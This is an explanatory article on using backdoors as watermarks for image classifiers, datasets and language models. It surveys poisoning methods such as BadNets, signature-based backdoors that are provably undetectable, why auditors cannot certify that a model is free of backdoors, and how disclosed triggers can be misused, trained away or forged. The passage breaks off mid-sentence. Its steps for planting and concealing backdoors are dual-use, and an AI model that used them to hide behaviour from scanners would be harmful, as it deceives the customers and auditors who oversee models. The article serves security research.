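# Security and auditing costs of using backdoors as model watermarks

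## How a watermark can be a backdoor

A backdoor watermark lets the owner of a machine-learning model prove that a copy of the model is theirs. During training, the owner teaches the model to give odd answers to certain secret inputs. If a suspicious service later gives the same odd answers, it is probably running a copy. Attackers use the same training step to hide malicious behaviour in models. Security researchers call a hidden behaviour trained into a model a backdoor if it appears only when a particular input or pattern, called the trigger, is present.

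In 2017, researchers at New York University showed that whoever trains an image classifier for somebody else can plant a backdoor in it. According to the trade news site CIO Dive, a team at IBM read that work and saw that owners could watermark their models the same way, by hiding a response of their own choosing. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) formalized the connection, with definitions under which a backdoor that is hard enough to remove yields a watermark.

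### Classifiers, and how to plant a backdoor in one

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, it might sort small photographs into ten classes, such as airplane, automobile and dog. Its predictions depend on a large collection of numbers called parameters. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (Boenisch, 2020) describes two phases. In training, an algorithm compares the model's predictions for many labelled photographs with their labels and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference. After training, the parameters stay fixed and the model labels photographs from outside the training set. Neither phase checks whether the training labels are correct. The model can learn any pattern in the examples that helps reduce the difference, including one that somebody put there on purpose.

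*Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes the steps of BadNets, the New York attack. The attacker picks a small pattern and a target label, stamps the pattern on some randomly chosen training images, changes their labels to the target, and trains the model on the altered and unaltered images together. In the altered images, only the pattern reliably predicts the label, so the trained model gives the target label when the pattern is present and classifies normally when it is not. In one of the paper's examples, the training data for a traffic-sign model include stop signs with a yellow square on them, labelled as speed-limit signs. A sticky note on a real stop sign could then cause a self-driving car not to stop. In face-recognition experiments that the paper summarises, only 50 altered images in a training set of 600,000 were enough to make a pattern such as a pair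 of glasses a fairly reliable trigger. Boenisch explains that neural networks can learn this extra behaviour because many of them have more parameters than their task needs.

### Marking a model and claiming it back

The first watermarks for neural networks, which date to 2017 according to *ROSE* (2022), were embedded directly in the parameters. The owner needs the parameters to read such a mark, and a thief who offers the stolen model as an online service will not hand them over. To check for a backdoor mark, the owner only has to send the service some inputs and look at the outputs.

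Suppose the model has ten classes. The owner collects 100 images unrelated to the task, such as abstract pictures, and gives each one a random class, so that one is labelled "automobile" and another "dog". The owner then trains the model on these labelled images together with the ordinary photographs. Adi and colleagues did this, including two of the secret images in every training batch. They also tried adding the images after ordinary training, and in some tests retraining the model removed that watermark much more easily than one trained in from the start.

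An insider may then copy the model's files, a hacker may get at them, or a licensed user may pass them on. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a large language model to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was one of Mistral's internal models, which an employee of an early-access customer had leaked.

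When the owner finds a service that looks like a copy, the owner sends it the 100 secret images and counts how many answers match the secret labels. An unrelated model will match about 10, however it classifies abstract pictures, because the owner drew each label at random from ten classes. A marked copy will match nearly all 100. In the experiments of Adi and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, an unmarked model matched 7% of the secret labels and a marked one matched 100%. On ordinary test photographs, the unmarked model was right 93.42% of the time and the marked one 93.81%, so nobody who uses the model normally would notice the mark. These are small image classifiers from 2018, but *ChainMarks* (2025) still uses the mark of Adi and colleagues as one of its points of comparison.

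The ownership claim rests on the gap between 10 and 100 matches. Boenisch describes the usual rule as a threshold, close to 1, on the share of matches. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) notes that no scheme can reduce the probability of a false match to zero, so the owner has to estimate it and make it acceptably small. In this example, the chance that an unrelated model matches 90 or more of 100 random labels is below one in 10^77. Even 30 matches would occur by chance only about once in 40 million attempts. This matters because a thief may well have reduced the number of matches by further training, or by pruning, which sets the smallest parameters to zero.

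This arithmetic assumes that the owner fixed the list before seeing the suspect's answers. Otherwise, a cheat could send 100 unusual pictures to a stranger's model, write down the answers, and present the result as a mark. Adi and colleagues prevent this by having the owner publish a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the list without revealing it, on a time-stamped public record. In the basic scheme, however, the judge later sees the images and labels, and Adi and colleagues concede that anyone who knows them can remove the mark by retraining the model. They consider this tolerable where an honest judge exists. *Knowledge-Free Black-Box Watermark and Ownership Proof for Image Classification Neural Networks* (2022) counts the need to submit the triggers as an extra security risk of the approach. The thief may also learn the triggers without the judge, since the verification queries go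 to the thief's own service and can be logged there. Using a mark of this kind therefore normally involves disclosure, meaning that someone other than the owner learns a trigger.

### Fixed lists and added patterns

The harm from disclosure depends on the kind of trigger. The 100 abstract pictures are a fixed list of secret inputs. Anyone who obtains the list knows the model's odd answers to those pictures, but because the owner chose pictures and labels at random, seeing part of the list reveals nothing about the rest. Nor can anyone use the list to make the model misread other inputs, such as a photograph of a stop sign. A fixed list can still do harm in a face-recognition system, where one memorised picture that returns an employee's name might open a door. In the experiments on 600,000 images, five altered examples were enough to make a single face work this way.

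The other kind of trigger is a pattern that the owner adds to inputs. Treat an image *x* as a grid of pixel values. Let *p* be the pattern and *m* a mask that is 1 where the pattern goes and 0 elsewhere. The triggered image is then

T(*x*) = (1 − *m*) ⊙ *x* + *m* ⊙ *p*

where ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. In words: keep the original picture outside the mask and paste the pattern inside it. Nothing in the formula restricts *x*. If the model has learned the pattern in general, T(*x*) gets the target label for photographs that the owner has never seen, and whoever learns *m* and *p* can push any input of their choice to that label. Disclosure of the list gives away 100 known mistakes, whereas disclosure of the pattern gives away a general means of control.

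Owners have reasons to choose the pattern anyway. They can stamp it on as many fresh images as they like, so they do not run out of test queries. A set of abstract pictures also looks nothing like the traffic of an ordinary photo service, and *ROSE* repeats a warning from earlier work that a suspect who can recognise the test queries can dodge verification. (The warning covers some visible and invisible overlays too, so a pattern is no guaranteed escape.)

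Both kinds appear in the best-known early catalogue of triggers, by Molloy, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, the IBM team's paper. It tests three types on two image benchmarks and reports correct verification in every case. Four members of the team also hold a patent, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2021), *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking*, which gives a worked example of each type with the same target label, "airplane":

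- **Content added to an image.** The owner prints the word "TEST" on photographs of cars and labels them "airplane". A car without the logo is still an automobile.
- **Noise.** The owner adds random speckle, drawn from a Gaussian distribution, to the photographs and relabels them in the same way.
- **Unrelated images.** The owner takes pictures from outside the task altogether, such as a handwritten "1", and labels those "airplane".

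Content marks use the same technique as BadNets, but for a benign purpose. Unrelated images resemble the abstract pictures used by Adi and colleagues, and *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) groups the two together.

Whether a watermark acts as a list of specific inputs or as a general pattern depends partly on what the model learns, which the owner does not fully control. Gu and colleagues note that a network may memorise one specific piece of noise, so that only that noise works, or it may generalise, so that any noise from the same distribution works. A model may also learn to call every handwritten "1" an airplane, though this is of little use to an attacker, who could get the same answer by sending a picture of an airplane. In the patent's preferred procedure, the stamped photographs all come from one class, cars, and Gu and colleagues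 expect the logo to work on any image. But some backdoors, including some in BadNets, respond to their pattern only on inputs from one class. The amount of control a disclosed pattern gives therefore needs to be measured on each marked model.

### From pictures to text

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) rather than choosing among ten classes, so the owner plants a secret prompt and a secret answer. This is usually done by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. Researchers increasingly call the planted pair a fingerprint, although Xu and colleagues note that the word used to refer only to ways of recognising a model without altering it. As before, the owner verifies the model by sending the prompt and checking for the answer. When the answer is an arbitrary string, chance matches are far rarer than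 one in ten, so a few pairs can provide as much evidence as 100 images.

Both kinds of trigger also exist for text. Xu and colleagues distinguish fingerprints that a model memorises from fingerprints that follow a rule. A memorised fingerprint responds only to the whole secret prompt. Some of these prompts are deliberate gibberish, and one method in their survey combines random characters with classical Chinese and Japanese tokens. Others read as ordinary questions, which makes them harder to spot. A rule-based fingerprint responds to any input that meets a condition, for example a set of trigger words spread across the instruction and the accompanying text, or a certain style combined with a certain subject. This kind of trigger is the textual counterpart of the "TEST" logo. Somebody who knew the rule could, in principle, slip the trigger words into a document that another person feeds to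 the model, and the model would give the planted answer instead of the one that person wanted.

### Marked datasets

Data owners have adopted the technique too, and much of what researchers know about its harms comes from their work. *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) addresses the problem that many public datasets carry an academic-use-only licence that nobody can enforce. The data owner stamps a pattern on a small share of the images, changes their labels to a target label, and publishes the whole set. Anyone who then trains a model on the data plants the backdoor without knowing it. To check a suspect model, the data owner queries it with stamped and unstamped copies of ordinary images and runs a statistical test on whether the stamp raises the probability of the target label. If the service returns only labels, the test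 uses those instead.

A dataset watermark creates the same type of backdoor as a model watermark with a content trigger, so evidence about one is relevant to the other. But a model owner controls the whole training process and can test the mark before release or try to limit what it does, whereas a data owner can alter only the examples. A dataset watermark also spreads to every model that learns it from the data, including models built by academics who comply with the licence.

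Li, Zhu and colleagues require a dataset mark to be harmless, which they define as a limit on how much accuracy a model may lose on ordinary inputs. Xu and colleagues use the word in nearly the same way for fingerprints on language models. Neither definition covers how a model behaves on triggered inputs once an outsider has the trigger, so a mark can meet either definition and still be open to misuse.

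### Who is affected

Four parties have a stake in a watermarked model. The owner trains it and plants the mark. The thief copies it. The customer runs it in a product, and may have obtained it lawfully without knowing about the mark. The auditor must determine whether the model hides any behaviour, sometimes with a scanner, a tool such as Neural Cleanse that searches for backdoors without knowing the trigger.

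A backdoor watermark exposes customers to misuse, because anyone besides the owner who obtains the trigger can set off the planted behaviour in every copy that still carries the mark, including lawful copies. It also complicates auditing. A marked model does contain a backdoor, so an accurate scan will flag it, and a clean result means the scanner missed it. The auditor can't tell from either result whether a backdoor is the owner's mark or an attacker's work.

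## What theory says about marks that cannot be detected or removed

A scanner may miss a backdoor because the scanner is weak, or because no efficient scanner could ever find it. An efficient method is one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Testing more scanners cannot settle which explanation is true, because a better scanner might still exist. Cryptographers instead assume that some well-studied mathematical problem is too hard for any efficient method, then prove that anyone who could efficiently find the backdoor could also efficiently solve that problem. Researchers have such proofs for some backdoors, which an owner can use as watermarks and an attacker can use for sabotage. Each proof covers one construction and an opponent with a particular kind of access, such as being able only to query the model or having its weights (the network's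 parameters).

### A mark that is hard to remove until the owner reveals it

Adi and colleagues define a backdoor as a trigger set *T*, which is a list of inputs, together with a wrong label for each input. A model carries the backdoor if it errs on at most a small share ε of ordinary inputs and departs from the planted labels on at most a share ε of *T*. A watermark needs more than this, so they define a strong backdoor, which has two further properties:

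- **Multiple trigger sets.** The procedure that draws a trigger set returns at least *n* inputs, and two sets drawn at random almost never overlap. A thief who runs the same procedure will not stumble on the owner's list.
- **Persistency.** Nobody can remove the backdoor cheaply without knowing *T*.

Persistency compares the time needed to remove a mark with the time needed to train a model. Suppose a method takes the marked model and, within time *t*, returns an accurate model without the backdoor. Persistency holds if every such method would also turn any other model, however inaccurate, into an accurate one within time *t*. A thief who could remove the mark that quickly could then train a good model from scratch just as quickly, and would have no reason to steal one.

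The proof needs two properties of the commitments that fix the owner's list: nobody can read the contents until the owner opens them (hiding), and the owner cannot change the contents afterwards (binding). The scheme has three steps:

1. The owner draws a backdoor and seals each of the *n* inputs and *n* labels in its own commitment. The 2*n* commitments are public. The list, with the random strings that open the commitments, stays secret.
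2. The owner trains the backdoor into the model.
3. In a dispute, the owner gives the secret material to a judge. The judge checks that the labels are wrong for the inputs, that the commitments open to them, and that the suspect model gives the planted label on all but a share ε of the list.

The binding property of the commitments stops a cheat from writing a list to fit a stranger's model. The proof that a thief cannot remove the mark relies on their hiding property. The thief has the marked model and the public commitments, and the proof assumes that he can remove the mark in a time *t* that is much too short for training. It then replaces the commitments, one at a time, with commitments to an unrelated list. Because the thief cannot tell what a commitment contains, no replacement can noticeably change his chance of success. After the last replacement, he can still remove the mark, though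 the commitments he holds have nothing to do with it. By persistency, his method would then produce an accurate model from any starting point in time *t*, which contradicts the assumption that *t* is too short for training.

This proof assumes persistency. Adi and colleagues support that assumption with experiments in which marks trained in from the start kept roughly the same match rate through four kinds of further training on the same task. Retraining on a new task weakened the marks more. After a marked ImageNet model was retrained on CIFAR-10, it matched only 24% of the secret labels, though chance would give about 0.1% with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Researchers have published attacks on the scheme since that 2018 work.

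The proof assumes the thief has the commitments but not the trigger set. Once the judge has opened the commitments and the contents have leaked, the thief can tell real commitments from replacements, so the step of the proof that swaps them fails. The definition of persistency does not cover a trigger set the thief knows, so removing the watermark by retraining on a leaked set does not contradict it.

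The guarantee fails only for the triggers that have leaked. An owner can plant several independent lists and reveal a new one in each dispute, up to the number the model can hold without losing accuracy. Adi and colleagues also sketch a zero-knowledge proof that would convince a judge without revealing the list. Using separate lists works for unrelated pictures but not for a stamped pattern such as the "TEST" logo, because a single revealed image gives the pattern away.

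### Triggers that carry a signature

An owner who wants fresh triggers without this weakness needs a rule that others cannot apply even after seeing it used. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) constructs such a rule while studying an attack. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells customers a service that changes a few minor digits in their applications so that the bank's model always approves the loan. The bank's tests on its own data will almost never include a triggered application.

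Formally, the dishonest trainer has two algorithms. One returns a model *h*′ and a secret key. The other takes any input *x* and the key, and returns a nearby input *x*′ to which *h*′ gives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test *A* can tell *h*′ from a model *h* that came out of the ordinary training procedure:

|Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h*′) = 1]| ≤ a negligible amount

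"Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than 1 over any polynomial as the key gets longer. The property is called black-box undetectability if the test can only query the model, and white-box undetectability, which is much stronger, if the test receives the model's complete description, including its weights.

Their first construction uses digital signatures. A signer has a private signing key and publishes a verification key. Anyone can use the verification key to check that a signature belongs to a message, but only the signing key can produce one. Even someone who has collected signatures on many messages of their own choosing cannot sign a new message. The backdoor then works as follows:

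1. Divide every input into three parts, *x* = (*w*, *y*, σ). Almost all of the input is *w*, a single bit is *y*, and σ is just long enough to hold a signature.
2. Build a model *h*′ that first checks whether σ is a valid signature on (*w*, *y*). If it is valid, the model gives the answer that *y* encodes. Otherwise, it gives the answer of the original model *h*.
3. To trigger the backdoor on any input, the holder of the signing key sets *y* to the desired answer, signs (*w*, *y*), and writes the signature into σ.

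For a signature of *n* bits, the trigger changes at most *n* + 1 places in the input, which can be places people do not notice. The owner does not have to retrain the model, because the signature check runs beside the original.

A tester who only sends queries can detect the backdoor only by finding an input on which *h* and *h*′ differ. Such an input contains a valid signature, which the tester would have to forge. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse) exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. Having the weights does not help the tester trigger the backdoor, because they contain the verification key but not the signing key. However, Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check, so the weights may well reveal that something is there, and the backdoor is undetectable only to testers limited to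 queries.

The construction is also non-replicable, which means that seeing triggered inputs gives someone who has the model at most a negligible advantage in making new ones, even if they can request triggered versions of as many inputs as they like. The definition compares this person with someone who has only the model, because many classifiers misclassify slightly altered inputs even without a backdoor, and anyone may find some of those.

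The proof considers two kinds of new successful input. If the input contains a new valid signature, the person has forged one, which is impossible by assumption. Otherwise, the input exploits an ordinary weakness of the model, and the other person could have found it too by generating their own pair of keys, putting their own verification key in the model and producing the triggered examples themselves. Goldwasser and colleagues first try a simpler design, which puts a secret string inside the model instead of using a signature scheme. This design lacks the same property because anyone who reads the string out of the network, or works it out from enough triggered inputs, can use the backdoor.

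Non-replicability would remove the worst harm of disclosure for an owner. A thief who logs verification queries can resend them and they will work again, perhaps on a lawful customer's copy, but he cannot turn an input of his choice into a trigger.

### A signature mark in practice

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) implemented this design for image classifiers, first as an attack and then as a watermark. The attack hides a message and its signature in the least significant bits of the pixels, where people cannot see them. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored model classified 92.29% of images correctly when the signature was misplaced by even a single pixel, and 0.80% when it was in the right place. On ImageNet, the figures were 80.11% and 1.03%.

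The watermark experiment used 100 images of handwritten digits, each signed and given a label computed from the image and a secret key. With valid signatures, the marked models gave the secret label for all 100 images. Without valid signatures, they matched 14% of the labels for CIFAR-10 and 0% for ImageNet. Accuracy on the ordinary task did not change, because the classifier itself is untouched. The signatures were sent separately from the images, so a thief's service that accepts only images could not receive them this way. The attack shows that an owner could put some signatures into the pixels, but a CIFAR-10 image has room for a 64-byte signature and not for a 2,420-byte signature from a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers.

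The attack also slows the model down. Extracting and checking the longer signature took up to 25.8 times as long as ordinary classification by a small network. A customer who times the answers might notice the delay, which the definition of black-box undetectability does not cover because it applies only to the answers themselves.

A more serious weakness is that a thief who has the model's files can look for the extra circuit and delete it, which leaves a fully accurate classifier without a mark. Ngo and colleagues prove that the watermark persists through any modification of the classifier as long as the signature check stays in place, but their threat model includes a thief who obtains the model through malware or an insider. They acknowledge that their schemes strictly require black-box access and that the mark does not survive distillation, in which a thief trains a new model on the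 old one's answers.

A backdoor that a thief can delete so easily is not persistent by the standard of Adi and colleagues. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network can be rebuilt, at similar size and with one more layer, so that further training by gradient descent leaves it unchanged. That protects the backdoor from a customer who innocently continues training, but a thief can still edit the network by hand. Current designs with a cryptographic proof put the mark in a separate circuit, which is easy to cut out. A mark trained into the same weights as the task is harder to cut out but has no such proof.

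### Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors for simpler models that stay hidden even from an inspector with full access to the model and its training data. In the method known as random Fourier features, the trainer fills the first layer of a network with random numbers, leaves them fixed, and trains only the output layer. A dishonest trainer uses the data the customer specified and changes only the distribution of the random numbers, giving it a faint regularity along one secret direction. Anyone who knows the direction can add a fixed vector to any input, which flips the sign of every feature and so reverses the classification.

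An inspector would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) to tell the doctored numbers from honest ones. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on these problems. A customer who checks the weights, the training data and the training computation will find nothing wrong. A similar construction works for networks with one hidden layer of another common type, under a different assumption about which problems are hard to solve.

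This backdoor would be dangerous as a mark because it is fully replicable. Its trigger is the same secret vector for every input, so an observer could use one triggered input to work out how to trigger all the others. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether any backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. They also left open whether the random-feature backdoors would survive further training, which matters because practitioners normally train every layer.

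According to Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Draguns and colleagues (2024) compile cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They claim the backdoor is unelicitable, meaning that people without the key cannot find an input that triggers it, even if they have the weights. Christiano and colleagues studied defenders who try to recognise a triggered input when it arrives. They showed that some classes of model have no efficient defence if the attacker can choose the model's function directly. Kaneko's comparison of this literature lists no construction claimed to have both white-box undetectability and non-replicability.

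Kaneko's own result concerns backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples, as in BadNets and most later attacks. Each backdoor has a rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If training on labelled examples installs a rule that also works on new inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. So an attacker cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for a defender to learn. Keeping a key secret does not stop the defender, because the key reaches the model only through the labels.

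To test this, Kaneko trained four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to give a fixed response to certain sequences of 16 numbers. In one version, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After 10,000 triggered examples, the models separated new triggers from non-triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and a defender with the same number of examples reached 85% to 93%. In the other version, the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, a problem closely related to those used in cryptography. Both the models and the defender stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The models fit 82% to 87% of their training examples, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

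The theorem covers reconstructing a backdoor's rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also requires the defender to obtain enough triggered examples, which may be the hard part. Kaneko tested this with rules that require several secret strings to appear together, similar to some rule-based fingerprints. Given only the weights and an existing tool that proposes likely triggers, the defender could reconstruct rules with up to eight strings. With ten strings, most attempts did not succeed within 10,000 examples.

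### A trade-off between marks and defences

Proofs about one construction leave open whether some other design could do better. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, approach this by asking what must exist for any classification task with two labels. They describe a game between Alice, who sends test questions, and Bob, who answers them, with a limit on how much computation each can use. There are three possible outcomes:

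- **A watermark.** Alice trains an accurate model and gives it to Bob with some questions. Somebody who trained a model independently can answer the questions well. Bob, working from Alice's model with limited computation, cannot, and he also cannot tell the questions from ordinary data.
- **An adversarial defence.** Bob trains an accurate model that either answers Alice's questions well or raises an alarm that they are not ordinary data. He raises no alarm when the data are ordinary.
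- **A transferable attack.** Alice can write questions that look ordinary and mislead every Bob with comparable computation, although she has never seen his model.

Their theorem is that at least one of these exists for every learnable task. If learning the task takes a circuit of size *S*, the watermark holds against thieves with somewhat less than √*S*, and the defence holds against attackers of that same limited size. The proof treats marking and mark removal as the two sides of a zero-sum game and looks at the value of the game when both play optimally. If Bob does well, his strategy for evading the mark becomes a defence. If he does badly, Alice has either a mark or a transferable attack. (Strictly, the result holds for input sizes that recur with a certain frequency, rather than for every large size.)

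A filter that protects customers by spotting triggered inputs as they arrive would also let a thief spot the owner's verification queries. But protecting customers does not always conflict with verifying ownership. Głuch and colleagues show that tasks with a limited range of possible rules have a defence against every attacker, and that some of these tasks also have a watermark, though only against thieves with very little computation. They also show that a transferable attack can exist only where the task is computationally complex in a cryptographic sense. The theorem does not identify which outcome applies to photographs or text, and it does not cover what happens once the verification queries become known.

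### Which marks in use have these guarantees

Owners plant several kinds of marks by training on chosen examples: the abstract pictures of Adi and colleagues, stamped logos, dataset watermarks and most language-model fingerprints. None of these has been proved undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through training data would probably fail the white-box test, since statistical methods already find traces of them. Someone who can only send queries would probably find it hard to guess a secret list of unpredictable pictures or gibberish prompts, but this has not been proved.

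Kaneko does not discuss watermarks, but the result should carry over to stamped patterns and rule-based fingerprints, which are rules planted through labels. If so, their owners cannot expect the rule to stay secret once somebody has the weights and enough triggered examples. Dataset owners are the most exposed because they control only the data. A thief with a log of 100 verification queries may have fewer examples than the theorem requires, though one example is enough to reveal a visible logo. Fixed lists, much like the memorised sequences in Kaneko's harder experiment, contain no rule to reconstruct. They rely instead on persistency, which remains an assumption and covers only the undisclosed part of the list.

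Model owners could do better by writing a signature check into the network, as Ngo and colleagues did. That would give them non-replicability under a standard assumption, but a thief with the files can remove the circuit that performs the check.

### What an audit can certify

The weak guarantees of current marks do not help an auditor who has to show that a model contains no backdoor, because an attacker can use the stronger constructions. If a backdoor is undetectable to somebody with the auditor's access, then by definition any scan that runs in a reasonable time and clears 99% of clean models also clears 99% of backdoored ones, give or take a negligible amount. A stricter scan that rejected nearly all backdoored models would also reject nearly all clean ones. Either way, the result gives the auditor practically no information about whether the backdoor is there.

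If an owner can hide a mark from every efficient test, an attacker can hide a malicious backdoor in the same way, and no efficient scan can certify that either is absent. The owner could reveal a signed trigger to show that a mark exists, but this would not rule out a second key held by the owner or someone else involved in the training. Robustness tests are limited for the same reason. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a model with an undetectable backdoor can look exactly like one that resists all small changes to its input, even though the key holder can slightly alter any input to change the answer.

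This limit depends on the auditor's access. It applies to every classifier when the auditor can only send queries, because anybody can add a signature check to any classifier. When the auditor has the weights, the proofs of Goldwasser and colleagues cover two families of network with a single hidden layer. They do not cover deep networks trained in the usual way, so there is no proof either that scanning a modern model's weights must fail or that it will succeed. A crude signature circuit may stand out on inspection, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that some signature checks fit into a network of only four layers. They expect these checks to look more like ordinary trained weights, but could not prove that the checks are hidden.

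An auditor can also try to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the trainer could use random numbers from a trusted source and prove that the training ran correctly. That suits a company that rents out computing power better than one that supplies the expertise and designs the training. They also analyse adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers, which disables triggers that are small compared with the noise. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can prepare larger or more robust triggers, and more noise makes the model less accurate. Treatments of this kind work regardless of who planted the backdoor, so one that disables an attacker's trigger is likely to disable an owner's mark of the same design.

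## Experiments on misusing a disclosed trigger

An accused service that logs the owner's queries may be able to recover the trigger from them. To test a service that returns probabilities, Li, Zhu and colleagues send it 100 ordinary images, each with and without the trigger, and subtracting one version from the other reveals the pattern. Anyone who has the pattern can make watermarked models misclassify other images, train the watermark out of a stolen copy, or create a competing watermark to confuse an ownership dispute. Nearly all measurements of these uses come from models trained on watermarked datasets.

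### Forcing wrong answers

A targeted mark sends every stamped image to one label chosen in advance. Li, Bai and colleagues, in *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (2022), warned that an outsider with the stamp can therefore steer any model trained on the marked data, and knows beforehand what it will answer. A year later, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Watermark*, proposed a way to measure the harm. They take the *N* images that an owner would use for verification, each with its true label *y*. They then compare a model Ĉ trained on marked data with a model *C* trained on unmarked data. The harmful degree *H* is the share of the images that the marked model gets wrong. The relatively harmful degree Ĥ subtracts the share that the clean model gets wrong:

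H = (1/N) Σ I{Ĉ(x̂ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ}

Ĥ = H − (1/N) Σ I{C(x̂ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ}

Here x̂ᵢ is the *i*-th verification image, and I{…} equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. If a marked model misreads 97 of 100 stamped images and a clean model misreads 10 of the same 100, the harmful degree *H* is 0.97 and the relatively harmful degree Ĥ is 0.87. Subtracting the clean model's error rate removes mistakes that a classifier would have made anyway. Guo and colleagues call a mark harmful if *H* is above 0.5 and Ĥ is above zero.

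They marked 10% of the training images in each dataset and averaged five runs. Three of the marks they tested, BadNets, Blended and WaNet, are ordinary targeted ones. Blended mixes a faint pattern into the image, and WaNet bends the whole image slightly without adding a pattern. Li, Bai and colleagues had already tested the same three on 50 classes from ImageNet, with 25,000 training images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The harmful degree did not exist yet, so the last column of the table gives their attack success rate, the share of stamped test images that received the target label.

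| Mark | CIFAR-10: *H* | CIFAR-10: Ĥ | Tiny-ImageNet: *H* | Tiny-ImageNet: Ĥ | ImageNet subset: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 100% |
| Blended | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 88% |
| WaNet | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 78% |

On CIFAR-10, the BadNets model misclassified every stamped verification image, although it classified 91.54% of ordinary images correctly. The stamp works just as reliably on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection of small photographs, but the relatively harmful degree is lower there because the clean model already misclassifies about 40% of the stamped images, compared with about 9% on CIFAR-10.

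The harm also increases as the proof of ownership gets stronger. On CIFAR-10, WaNet produced the target label on 97.3% of verification images, and its harmful degree is 0.97. If the owner verifies with images from classes other than the target, every match is also a misclassification, so strengthening the evidence makes the trigger more useful to anyone else who knows it. Guo and colleagues conclude that no backdoor-based dataset watermark can be truly harmless, although some owners try to weaken this link by using watermarks that cause unpredictable errors or correct answers.

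The subtler marks succeeded less often on ImageNet. Among images that the model classifies correctly without a mark, Blended succeeded on 85% and WaNet on 73%, while BadNets still succeeded on all of them. A 73% success rate would not hinder an outsider much if they can submit a second image after the first fails.

Li, Zhu and colleagues found similar success rates on data other than photos. They planted a word or a sentence in movie reviews and encyclopedia entries, and a small extra cluster of connections in social network graphs. Models assigned the target label to at least 99.8% of triggered texts and at least 99.4% of triggered graphs. They marked 10% of the training examples, but for most of the marks 1% already gave a high success rate, so a data owner cannot rely on marking fewer examples to weaken the trigger.

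### Training the mark away

A thief who learns the trigger can also retrain the mark away, as Adi and colleagues conceded. He stamps the trigger on his own pictures, gives them their true labels, and trains the stolen model a little further until the stamp no longer changes the model's answer. If the trigger is a fixed list of pictures, he trains the model on those pictures with new labels. Hitaj and Mancini (2018) observed in *Have You Stolen My Model?* that verifying ownership in front of the accused gives him everything he needs to do this, so an owner who expects several public disputes needs many marks.

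Hitaj and Mancini reached this conclusion by argument and did not run the retraining, but removal without the trigger has been tested. Li, Zhu and colleagues retrained the final layers of their marked models on 10% of the original training images, all unstamped. This weakened the mark most on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, but even there the stamp still produced the target label on more than 60% of images, compared with 0.5% by guessing. The owner would still have overwhelming evidence. Pruning weakened the mark substantially only when it also greatly reduced accuracy. A thief who knows the trigger does not have to guess which behaviour to remove, so it would be surprising if the mark survived nearly as well. These experiments do not show how few stamped examples he would need.

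If the owner uses lists, each can be as short as 20 pictures. With ten classes and random labels, an unrelated model would match all 20 about once in 10^20 attempts, so 100 abstract pictures would be enough for five disputes. However, a short list leaves less room for matches lost to further training. Using five stamps for the five disputes instead would give outsiders five ways to control the model.

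Disclosure can help honest customers too. A customer who has the model's files and knows the trigger can remove the mark as the thief does, and then nobody can use the trigger against that copy. A customer who only rents access has to rely on the provider to remove the mark.

Hitaj and Mancini also tested ways for thieves to defeat verification before they have seen any triggers. In one experiment, they combined seven classifiers of handwritten digits, each with its own ten abstract trigger pictures, and returned the majority answer. An owner could then confirm at most 25.5% of the planted labels on average, or 34% with three classifiers. Hitaj and Mancini regard this as too little to claim ownership, which is reasonable with ten pictures. But if the same rate held with 100 pictures, an unrelated model would match 25 or more labels only about once in 75,000 attempts.

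The other attack needs only one stolen model. The thief trains a small detector on the model's internal features to distinguish abstract pictures from photographs, and the service gives a random answer to any input the detector flags as a trigger. Detectors built from five ImageNet models were 93% to 96% accurate.

### Inventing a rival mark

An accused company can also leave the mark in place and answer the claim with a mark of its own. Li, Zhu and colleagues had found that a randomly different stamp does not set off a marked model, which seemed to tie the behaviour to the owner's pattern. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Forging the Unforgeable*, showed that an accused company can nevertheless construct a different stamp that does. Their scenario is a company that trained a model on a published, watermarked dataset and learns about the mark only when the data owner accuses it. The company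 then takes these steps:

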